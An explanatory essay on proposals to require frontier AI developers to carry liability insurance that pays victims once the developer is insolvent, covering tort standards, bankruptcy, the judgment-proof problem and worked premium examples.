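# Mandatory insurance for AI harms that frontier developers could not pay for themselves

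## Liability, bankruptcy and insurance: the background

A proposal in AI governance would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to carry liability insurance for harm to other people that they could not pay for themselves. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion after debts sells an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on its own, to an electricity company. In January the agent shuts down a regional grid. People die of cold, burst pipes flood houses, and the damage comes to $45 billion. The developer goes bankrupt long before it has paid that sum, and the victims bear most of the loss. Under the proposal, an insurer would have agreed in advance, for an annual premium, to pay claims above the first $10 billion, up to some limit. The developer would still lose everything it had before the insurer paid anything. The law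 professor Weil argues for compulsory cover in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) on the grounds that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, and that court judgments above that value add no deterrence.

### Tort law and damages

A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm the law will remedy, usually with money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, though legislatures can change it. The winner of a tort suit normally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to return the injured person to their position before the harm. For example, a person who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to someone's property may owe the owner $3,000 (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). Courts can also award money for pain and suffering, and after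 especially bad conduct they can add punitive damages, which exceed the loss and serve only to punish. Statutes and the Constitution limit some awards.

An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A householder in the frozen region can therefore sue the developer without having a contract with it or ever having used its product. The developer and the electricity company can agree on which of them pays for what, but they cannot waive the rights of people outside that agreement.

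Victims cannot always collect damages from the person most directly to blame. If a terrorist group uses a model to build a weapon, the group is liable for the deaths, but such users often lack the money to pay or are beyond the reach of the courts, as Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*. Victims then look to the developer, and whether they have a claim against it depends on the standard of liability.

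### Negligence or strict liability

The ordinary standard for liability is negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury directly enough to count. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the textbook examples of a pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and dynamite blasting that causes damage from flying rubble. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain risky even when done carefully. Sellers of defective products also face a form of strict liability.

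According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only negligence clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, and no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. That question may matter less than it seems. Weil explains in *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a claim about a product's design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which in practice is close to negligence. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products and leaves fault-based claims to national law. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a breach of the safety duties in the EU's AI Act can trigger a presumption that a product was defective.

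The choice of liability standard matters most when an AI system causes harm that nobody knows how to prevent. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases look for a specific precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and the defendant did not. They do not ask whether a driver who hit a pedestrian had a good enough reason to make the trip, and Weil expects that they will not ask whether a developer should have trained a model at all. If no known precaution would have prevented the harm, the victims would lose a negligence case.

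Ramakrishnan thinks this gets the doctrine wrong. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that releases a model with a large remaining risk could be negligent in the same way. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The defendants all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for instance, faces a suit over the death by suicide of a teenager whom its chatbot allegedly encouraged, and it responded that it had tested the model thoroughly before release.

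Ramakrishnan probably has the stronger argument on the doctrine. But victims would still have to prove carelessness, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls that an impossible burden. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, with thresholds such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without further proof.

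Strict liability is also weak when the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the cautious release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the company either way, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the cautious release, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care, and the company would survive. The example assumes that nobody charges the company for the additional $4 trillion of possible damage. The idea behind the insurance proposal is that an insurer covering part of that amount would have reason to charge more for the riskier release, although no insurer could pay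 sums this large.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability because of its cost. Many injured people already have health insurance or similar cover, so a company's liability policy often duplicates that cover. Customers pay for the duplication through higher prices, and the added safety may not be worth it to them. This objection is serious for everyday injuries to users, but weaker for the householders in the grid accident, who never bought the developer's product and would not benefit from lower prices if the developer were not liable.

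### What victims collect when a developer fails

Under either standard, a judgment is worth only what the winner can collect. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested, but the corporation's creditors cannot take their houses or savings to cover the rest. Even the Future of Life Institute's bill mostly preserves this protection. It would hold a parent company liable if it directs the training or release of models from day to day, but it exempts passive investors and lenders. It also does not require insurance, so a victim could win easily under it and still find that the defendant cannot pay.

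A company that cannot pay what it owes can file for bankruptcy, which halts creditors' actions against it. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells the company's property and distributes the proceeds. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the managers usually stay in charge, the business keeps running, and creditors vote on a plan that changes what it owes them. The premise of Chapter 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), is that a working company is worth more than its parts. A class of creditors accepts the plan if more than half of its members vote in favour and they hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to the class. An AI developer could therefore leave Chapter 11 and keep training models while its victims wait for partial payment.

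Bankruptcy law also ranks the claims. Secured creditors, who lent against particular assets such as a data centre, are paid first from the proceeds of those assets. Certain wages, consumer deposits and taxes come next, and the New York City Bar Association's *Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* defines unsecured creditors as all the rest. People the company injured usually belong to this last group, along with its suppliers and bondholders. Creditors of equal rank share what remains in proportion to their claims, and the law firm Troutman warns that general unsecured creditors may get little or nothing. Shareholders rank below all creditors.

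The developer in the grid accident might own $20 billion of assets and, before the accident, owe $10 billion: $4 billion to secured lenders, $1 billion in wages and taxes, and $5 billion to suppliers and bondholders. The $10 billion difference is its solvency limit, the largest judgment it could pay from its own resources before failing. After the secured lenders, employees and tax office are paid, $15 billion remains. The victims are owed $45 billion and the suppliers and bondholders $5 billion, so each receives 30 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $13.5 billion and go without $31.5 billion. The suppliers and bondholders lose $3.5 billion, though they had no part in the accident. This calculation assumes that the assets sell for their full value, which is optimistic when the company's main product has just caused a regional blackout.

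### The parts of a liability policy

Under a liability policy, the policyholder pays a premium, normally once a year, and the insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to other people. A chemical company, for example, might buy this cover from two insurers. The company bears the first $5 million of any loss itself, which is its deductible, and the primary insurer pays the next $25 million. The second insurer sells an excess layer, a policy that starts where the one below it stops, and pays up to $50 million of any loss above $30 million.

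A policy's attachment point is the size of loss at which it starts to pay, here $5 million for the primary policy and $30 million for the excess layer. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, here $25 million and $50 million. If a loss exceeds $80 million, the company is liable for the rest.

| Total loss | Deductible | Primary insurer pays | Excess insurer pays | Left with the company |
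|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $5m | $15m | nothing | nothing |
| $60m | $5m | $25m | $30m | nothing |
| $100m | $5m | $25m | $50m | $20m |

Suppose the excess insurer estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a loss that uses up its whole layer, and ignores smaller losses for simplicity. It expects to pay an average of $500,000 a year. It will charge more than that, because it has expenses and must keep $50 million available. It may also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer has taken on 60% of the layer, the excess insurer still pays its $50 million after a $100 million loss, then collects $30 million from the reinsurer.

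The proposal would require AI developers to carry insurance triggered by insolvency, which is an excess layer with no primary policy beneath it. Its attachment point, the loss above which the insurer starts to pay, is very high. It is set at the developer's solvency limit, so everything the developer owns serves as the deductible.

Weil argues that yearly insurance contracts can suit a technology that changes within months, because commercial liability policies cover a firm's operations as a whole and insurers adjust the premium as those operations change. In workers' compensation, for example, an insurer bases the premium on the employer's estimated payroll and corrects it at the end of the year, once the actual payroll is known. An AI developer's insurer could likewise reassess the risk whenever the developer starts a new frontier training run or publishes a model's weights, the numbers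 that let anyone run it.

### Why an insurance requirement depends on liability

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, however great the damage. Weil and Arnold (2025) raised this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that incentives to buy insurance could by themselves make frontier AI companies take account of the harm they do to others. They wrote that a company that does not expect courts to hold it liable has no reason to buy cover. Forcing it to buy does not solve the problem, because the price of the policy would no longer track the risk.

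Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. If victims could recover only a fifth of their losses in court, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would reduce the public's expected losses by $5 million a year, but the insurer's expected payments by only $1 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, a developer that held its compulsory policy and obeyed the law would have no financial reason to spend $3 million a year on the measure.

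Weil and Arnold list four ways in which liability might fall short: gaps in existing law, new safe harbours, federal preemption and under-enforcement. Ramakrishnan describes one gap, which is that negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no negligence claim. A safe harbour shields a company from suits if it meets certain standards, as California's failed SB 813 would have done for developers that met a private body's rules. Preemption means that Congress displaces state tort law, wholly or in part. Under-enforcement includes valid claims that victims never bring because proving them would cost too much. In each case, insurers pay out less even though the risk of harm is unchanged.

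Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, since both make a company pay for damage that strangers would otherwise bear. They think a direct tax on AI risk would not work because nobody can measure the risk beforehand, whereas courts will generally be able to trace a harm to a particular AI system once it has happened. The difficulty of measuring risk beforehand also complicates insurance, because insurers must set premiums before any harm occurs, and Weil and Arnold acknowledge that at least some of the risks will be difficult to model.

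## The judgment-proof problem and how far frontier developers have it

In the grid accident, the victims went without $31.5 billion because the developer ran out of money. The developer's limited assets also affect what it does before any accident, because it cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if a court could order it to pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), an economist at Harvard Law School, uses the term this way in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, though some writers keep it for people with no assets at all. He gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it could do only $30,000 of harm.

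The judgment-proof problem is the weakened incentive to take care that results when people cannot pay for the harm they do. According to *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Logue 1994), the economic purposes of tort law are to discourage accidents that are worth preventing and to compensate the victims of other accidents. People who cannot pay undermine both purposes.

Shavell separates two effects on behaviour, one on whether a company engages in a risky activity and one on how much care it takes. An electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would lose only the $100 million. Once the plant is running, the company may also spend too little on safety.

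### A model of the problem

The standard model needs only a few quantities. A firm spends an amount x each year on precautions. The probability of an accident that year, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm L, and the firm's solvency limit is A. Society bears the cost of the precautions and the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

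The firm bears the cost of the precautions and its expected payments to victims:

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

The term min(L, A) means the smaller of L and A. This version follows Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. It assumes strict liability and a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that regards a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. If A is at least as large as L, the two sums are identical and the firm does what is best for society, but if A is smaller, the sums differ.

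Suppose a developer with a solvency limit of $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion accident. A precaution costing $0.4 billion a year, perhaps a large team that tests and monitors the model's behaviour, would cut that chance to 0.5%.

| | Cost of precaution | Expected harm to society | Society's total | Firm's expected payments | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
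| Without the precaution | nothing | $2bn | $2bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| With the precaution | $0.4bn | $1bn | $1.4bn | $0.25bn | $0.65bn |

The precaution saves society $1 billion a year in expected harm, 2.5 times its $0.4 billion cost. It saves the firm only $0.25 billion, so the firm declines it. The firm would accept if its solvency limit were at least $80 billion, because half a percent of $80 billion is $0.4 billion.

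Real firms choose among many precautions, and in the model they stop spending on care when the last dollar saves them one dollar of expected payments. Society would be best off if they continued until the last dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm. Since L is four times A in the example, one more dollar of care at the firm's stopping point would still prevent about $4 of expected harm. Shavell proves that a firm with fewer assets takes less care and that the total cost to society rises as a result.

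The developer can similarly make the wrong decision about whether to run the model at all. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year from the model before counting accidents. It expects to pay victims $0.5 billion a year, so it goes ahead. But even with the precaution, the precaution and the expected harm together cost society $1.4 billion a year. If the model's total benefit to society is only the $1 billion the developer earns, the developer should not run it.

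### How negligence changes the result

The problem is smaller under negligence, as Ramakrishnan's example of the two release strategies suggested. If the court treats the $0.4 billion precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The developer therefore takes the precaution, because it would otherwise expect to pay $0.5 billion in damages. With these numbers, negligence leads the developer to take the precaution at any solvency limit above $40 billion, while strict liability does so only from $80 billion. Shavell proves that, in general, firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence, because care removes their liability entirely instead of only making it less likely.

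Victims would still have to prove carelessness under a negligence rule, though, and a careful developer would pay nothing for the $1 billion a year of expected harm that remains, so the rule would not affect its decision to run the model. A developer with a solvency limit of $10 billion would skip the precaution under either rule, since it expects to lose only $0.1 billion a year by doing so.

### Why firms do not insure themselves

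A firm could solve the problem by insuring itself for the full $200 billion, but it has no financial reason to. Even an insurer with no expenses or profits would have to charge $2 billion a year. Without insurance, the firm expects to pay only $0.5 billion a year. The other $1.5 billion of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm in this position never buys cover. A firm that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed some critical level. Weil expects the same of AI developers and therefore wants the law to require them to buy it.

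Logue notes that even an insured firm can be judgment-proof for losses above its policy limit. Logue ends by asking whether requiring everyone to carry unlimited liability insurance would eliminate the problem, and concedes that this could be enormously expensive.

When customers are the people at risk, they will pay more for a safer product if they can tell that it is safer, so a firm can profit from taking care even if no one could ever collect damages from it. Shavell therefore thinks that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's only potential victims are its own customers. The householders in the grid accident were not customers, so they could not encourage care by paying more for a safer product.

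### When the victims pay for part of the precaution

The model so far assumes that taking care does not reduce the assets a firm has to compensate victims. This holds for a driver who pays attention to the road, which takes effort but no money, but not for an AI developer that hires testers and buys computing power. If the developer later fails, victims cannot claim the money it spent on these precautions, so they have in effect paid for part of them.

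Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that because of this hidden subsidy a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the argument. After spending x on care, the firm has A − x left, so when it cannot pay in full its expected cost is:

x + p(x) × (A − x)

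Each extra dollar a firm spends on care leaves a dollar less for victims to collect, so the firm saves that dollar if an accident happens. The dollar's expected cost to the firm is therefore 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the chance of an accident at care level x. If that chance were 40%, each dollar of care would cost the firm 60 cents. In this model, a firm with few assets takes too little care, a richer one can take too much, and one rich enough to pay for both the care and the harm takes the right amount.

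The subsidy is very small for rare accidents. At a probability of 1%, a dollar of care costs the firm 99 cents. The developer in the example would have $49.6 billion left after paying for its precaution, so its expected payments with the precaution would be $248 million instead of $250 million. Beard's effect would therefore save it $2 million a year on a precaution that costs $400 million. Even at a probability of 10%, a discount of ten cents on the dollar would do little to increase the care taken by a firm that ignores three-quarters of the harm. Shavell notes that, in general, the effect matters less when harm is less likely.

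Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) prove in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that the subsidy also fails to produce excessive care when a precaution makes accidents smaller but not rarer. Suppose the developer could limit how much of the grid each agent controls, which would cut the harm from an accident from $200 billion to $100 billion. If the annual probability of an accident were 1%, society would save an expected $1 billion a year. The developer would save nothing, because an accident would still wipe out its $50 billion.

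A developer in this position has no financial reason to pay for damage control unless it would bring the loss close to or below what the developer can pay. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm may give up damage control and spend too much on making accidents rarer, even when the best mix of the two would have kept it solvent. This seems a serious problem for AI, because slow releases and the ability to shut a system down quickly are partly ways of keeping an accident small.

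### Problems that more money would not solve

Developers can also take too little care for reasons that have little to do with their solvency limit. One way to check for such reasons is to imagine that the developer in the example had $500 billion, enough to pay for the whole accident. If it would still decline the precaution, something other than the judgment-proof problem is leading it to take too little care.

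A developer might be overconfident. If it believes the chance of an accident is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it will think that halving the chance saves $0.1 billion a year, and will refuse to pay $0.4 billion to do so. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects overconfidence to be common in frontier AI because the industry is young and has had little experience of major accidents, and because venture capital rewards founders who take large risks. The evidence is indirect, since most of it comes from research on consumers and on managers in other industries.

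The developer might expect the government to rescue it. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the government would pay the entire $200 billion. It then expects the precaution to save it $0.4 billion a year instead of $1 billion, so it has no reason to prefer taking the precaution. Trout calls this "charity hazard". It arises only when the disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the government thinks it cannot do without the industry.

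The government might also rescue a developer without bailing it out, by paying for emergency services and relief for the victims, or by helping the company recover with cheap loans and contracts. Trout found that such help was quite limited after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, though the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency response. Trout also points out that a disaster that turns the public and regulators against the industry makes a bailout less likely. Developers should therefore not count on a bailout, but some might do so anyway.

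Finally, the harm might be non-compensable, meaning that no one could collect a court judgment for it. Weil includes disasters that would bankrupt any defendant and disasters that would leave the courts unable to function properly. A company with $500 billion has no more reason to fear a lawsuit over the second kind than a company with $5 billion. Ordinary insurance cannot help much with non-compensable harm, and proposed remedies belong in the discussion of how much cover insurers can supply.

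In practice, one developer can have all of these problems at once. Trout thinks competition matters too, because developers are racing for market share and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its competitors. An insurance requirement could be worth having for these reasons even if every developer could pay for its accidents, but that argument is separate from the judgment-proof problem.

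### What a developer could pay

Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on their solvency limits, which their accounts do not show directly. The three obvious measures of a developer's limit can differ enormously.

Cash is the money a company could hand over at once, and it is the most certain of the three, but fast-growing developers spend it quickly. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to figures Trout collected, and its projections at the time implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026.

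Liquidation value is what a company's property would fetch if a trustee sold it off piece by piece. For a developer, this may be low compared with the price of its shares, because much of what it owns is algorithms, a brand and its employees' knowledge. The employees can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce noncompete agreements. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit.

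Developers own some valuable hardware. Trout estimates that the 200,000 chips in Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, were worth about $4 billion. But investors valued xAI at $80 billion at the time, so the chips came to 5% of its value. Trout could not establish whether xAI owned or rented them.

Market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic's was about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of public trading in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic might be unable to pay a judgment of that size, because its share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, and a large accident could destroy many of them.

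A company whose cash doesn't cover a judgment can try to sell new shares. Investors will buy them only if the business is worth more than the judgment, and they will value it after the accident, when customers may have left, the government may have suspended the model, and other victims may be suing. So the most the company can raise is roughly what its business would be worth at that point without the judgment.

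Anthropic, valued at $1.75 trillion, would be unable to pay a $200 billion judgment if the accident also reduced its value by about 89%. For a $1 trillion judgment, a fall of 43% would be enough. These figures ignore any difficulty in raising the money quickly, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

A fall of that size is plausible for a company whose main product has just caused a catastrophe, though it has not yet happened to a frontier developer. Nuclear power offers a partial comparison. Trout reports that Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. An AI accident could likewise reduce the value of every developer at once, and investors who had lost money on the others might be unwilling to rescue the one responsible.

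Share prices can also move a long way without any accident. According to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the $83 offer price, then fell below it within a week, and the company lost more than $250 billion of market value. In early December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion.

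Market value may be too high a measure of what a developer could pay, but liquidation value is probably too low if the business could carry on. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the victims might receive shares in the surviving company, and so a part of its future profits. The solvency limit of a large developer therefore lies somewhere between what its property would sell for and what its business would be worth after the accident. For a company like Anthropic, that range could exceed a trillion dollars.

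Developers can also reduce how much they could pay in damages. A company that borrows $10 billion against its data centres and pays the money out to shareholders has $10 billion less for future victims, because the lender is repaid first in bankruptcy. A parent company might also train its models in a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the parent liable, but victims cannot rely on this. Google's wealth therefore protects victims only if they can sue Google itself or a company with similar assets.

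### What the owners stand to lose

When a developer fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which this gives firms a motive to survive. If accidents are the main threat to a firm's survival, it may take more care than the judgment-proof model predicts, and possibly more than is best for society. If the main threat is running out of money because the business does badly, it takes even less care than that model predicts, because spending on safety uses money it needs to survive.

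Trout thinks most AI start-ups are in the second position. They were losing money in 2025 and needed investors to keep believing in their growth, so falling behind a competitor probably seemed a more immediate danger than a rare catastrophe. A company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars is under less of this pressure. Its owners also have a very valuable business to lose, which should make them more careful than its liquidation value alone would suggest.

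But future profits do not remove the problem, because the owners cannot lose more than the whole company. If an accident would already cost them the company, they have no further financial reason to prevent it from being larger.

### Testing developers against a $20 billion judgment

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products, asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. The figure is Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company, not of the harm that AI could do.

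Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Trout thought it extremely unlikely that another $20 billion of liability would leave any of these large technology companies unable to pay.

Smaller developers had far fewer resources. Mistral, a French company, had annual revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion. Imbue had revenue of less than $10 million and a valuation of about $1 billion. Trout expected that a sudden $20 billion judgment would bankrupt such companies and leave victims only partly compensated.

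Anthropic and OpenAI were hard to classify. Neither was likely to have $20 billion of spare cash, but both might have raised it from investors. Trout thought Anthropic was the start-up most likely to manage this if its investors did not panic. OpenAI's investors might put in more money, or they might try to sell, and then the company could soon be bankrupt.

Trout judged xAI to be safer because of Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion. This seems too generous, because shareholders have limited liability. Musk could have chosen to pay victims but would not normally have had to.

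The table compares the valuations with Trout's $20 billion and with the $200 billion accident in the model.

| Developer | Valuation | Date | $20bn judgment as a share of valuation | $200bn judgment as a share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | low trillions | mid-2025 | 2% or less | 20% or less |
| Anthropic | about $60bn | 2025 | 33% | 333% |
| Anthropic | about $1.75tn | November 2026 | 1% | 11% |
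| OpenAI | $300bn | March 2025 | 7% | 67% |
| xAI | $80bn | March 2025 | 25% | 250% |
| Mistral | about $6bn | mid-2025 | 333% | 3,333% |

Since Trout wrote, Anthropic's valuation has risen about 29-fold, and the share sale raised about $81 billion. If Anthropic itself, rather than its earlier investors, sold those shares, the proceeds alone would pay a $20 billion judgment four times over, as long as it has not spent them. Trout's doubts about Anthropic no longer apply to a judgment of that size. OpenAI had the higher valuation of the two in 2025, but a private valuation does not show how much cash a company has, and OpenAI's investors could still desert it after an accident. Anthropic's success does not make small developers any more able to compensate the victims of an accident.

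Trout concluded, with some surprise, that the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason to require insurance from frontier developers. This contradicted earlier work by Trout and by Weil. As part of the argument, Trout imagines that Altman and Musk had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident, and doubts that they would run their companies much differently.

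The thought experiment is weaker than it looks. A company worth $300 billion already has a great deal to lose, and moving some of its money into a reserve does not greatly change that amount. The judgment-proof model would also predict little change in the company's behaviour, because behaviour in that model depends on the gap between the most the company could pay and the harm it could cause. A cash reserve of $20 billion closes very little of that gap if the harm could be in the trillions.

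### Harms larger than any developer

Weil claims that judgments above a developer's liquidation value add no deterrence, referring to harms much larger than $20 billion. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a 2025 article for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Friedman likewise argues that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. Both compare such a catastrophe with Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman adds that someone might use an AI system to spread a more destructive virus.

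Anthropic's market value in November 2026 was about 11% of that sum. Even if the accident did no damage to the business and the owners handed over every share, the victims would not receive almost nine-tenths of what they were owed. Roughly the same would be true of any company valued in the low trillions. For a disaster on this scale, it hardly matters whether a company's assets are measured at liquidation value or market value.

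Weil's claim is too simple for smaller disasters, where a developer's ability to pay matters a great deal. A developer with a valuable business may be able to pay far more than its property would sell for in liquidation. Its owners would lose that business in a bankruptcy, so a judgment above liquidation value can still deter them. Under a negligence rule, a developer may take proper care even if it could not pay for all the harm from an accident.

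Trout and Weil are therefore each mostly right, but about different sizes of harm. An accident costing $20 billion would bankrupt small developers but probably not Google or Anthropic. An accident costing several hundred billion dollars could bankrupt any of them, depending on how much of the business survived. Every developer is judgment-proof for harms above a few trillion dollars.

If Trout is right that $20 billion is the most that insurers could cover, a policy of that size adds little to a rich developer's incentives. If the company with the $50 billion solvency limit bought $20 billion of cover above that limit, and its insurer cut the premium by the full reduction in expected claims, the precaution would save the company $0.35 billion a year. That is still less than the $0.4 billion the precaution costs. The company would need $30 billion of cover to recover the cost of the precaution.

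A small developer with a solvency limit of $1 billion and no insurance would pay at most $5 million a year to cut the probability of the same $200 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. With $20 billion of cover on the same terms, it would pay up to $105 million a year.

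## Cover that begins when the developer can no longer pay

Insolvency-triggered cover is liability insurance that pays victims only for harm above the developer's solvency limit. Suppose an accident does harm L, the developer can pay at most A, and the policy limit is C. When the harm exceeds A, the loss divides as follows:

- The developer pays A.
- The insurer pays L − A, up to a maximum of C.
- The victims go without anything above A + C.

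The developer in the earlier model had a solvency limit of $50 billion and might cause a $200 billion accident. With $150 billion of cover, the developer would pay $50 billion, the insurer would pay $150 billion, and the victims would recover all their losses. If the harm were $230 billion instead, $30 billion of their losses would go uncompensated.

### How the premium changes the developer's decision

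A fair premium equals the average amount the insurer expects to pay out, with nothing added for expenses or profit. At a 1% annual chance of an accident, the fair premium for $150 billion of cover is $1.5 billion a year. The $0.4 billion precaution halves the chance of an accident, so it also halves the premium.

| | Cost of precaution | Premium | Expected payments from own assets | Developer's total |
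|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | nothing | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | $2bn |
| With the precaution | $0.4bn | $0.75bn | $0.25bn | $1.4bn |

The uninsured developer declined the precaution because it would have saved only $0.25 billion. The insured developer saves another $0.75 billion on its premium, so it takes the precaution. Its annual cost is now x + p(x) × A + p(x) × (L − A), which simplifies to x + p(x) × L, the cost to society in the earlier model.

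The premium also affects whether the developer runs the model at all. Without insurance, the developer ran the model because it earned $1 billion a year before accident costs. With insurance, it loses $0.4 billion a year on the same earnings, even with the precaution, so it shuts the model down. Weil accepts this consequence and argues that a company that cannot afford the premium for a risky practice should slow down or change direction.

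But a model may be worth more to the public than its developer earns from it, so a full premium could deprive the public of a worthwhile model. Partly for this reason, Trout (2024) calls for a legal cap on developers' liability in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which would keep premiums affordable.

The calculation assumes that the insurer can observe the precaution and lowers the premium by the full reduction in expected claims. Shavell finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. The calculation also assumes that someone will sell $150 billion of cover, more than seven times what Trout thinks insurers could offer a single company.

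### Where the idea came from

The design has no obvious single inventor. The universal, unlimited insurance that Logue asked about in 1994 shares its compulsion and very high policy limit. But Logue imagined policies with no deductible, whereas cover that starts at insolvency has a deductible as large as the developer can pay.

Trout's 2024 paper credits Logue and applies the idea to AI, using nuclear power as the precedent. It proposes strict liability for catastrophic AI accidents, backed by compulsory insurance and capped well above what developers could probably pay. Trout argues that this higher, insured cap would improve the incentive for care, because insolvency already caps what a company pays. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would only make them do less. The paper does not propose starting cover where the developer's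 money runs out.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, Weil said that a judgment for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and go mostly unpaid, and that existing insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. Weil's main remedy was punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Under Friedman's proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the other frontier developers, rather than an insurer, would jointly owe whatever a failed developer could not pay. Friedman modelled this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies cover claims against an insurer that has failed.

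Trout's 2025 article attributes the bankruptcy trigger to Weil, citing Weil's then unpublished paper *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that starts after the company has exhausted all its assets, to minimise moral hazard, the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss. In a 2026 essay, Weil gives the reason for such a trigger, that judgments above a company's liquidation value deter nothing, but asks only for "cost-sharing that keeps the insured parties exposed", which would also fit a policy with a much smaller deductible.

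### Why developers would not buy it voluntarily

Unlike an ordinary liability policy, which protects the buyer's own assets, insolvency-triggered cover protects only other people. A developer therefore has no more reason to buy it than to buy the full insurance in the earlier model. A developer that did buy it would have $1.5 billion a year less than its competitors to spend on chips and researchers.

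Customers often require their suppliers to carry insurance, and Trout reports that AI developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber policies. Those policies meet the customers' needs, but Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If so, they would pay nothing for the grid accident. The householders with frozen pipes have no contract with the developer through which they could demand better cover.

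Lenders have more influence, because they can refuse to lend. But they would want only enough insurance to protect their loans, which may be far less than the harm an accident could do to strangers.

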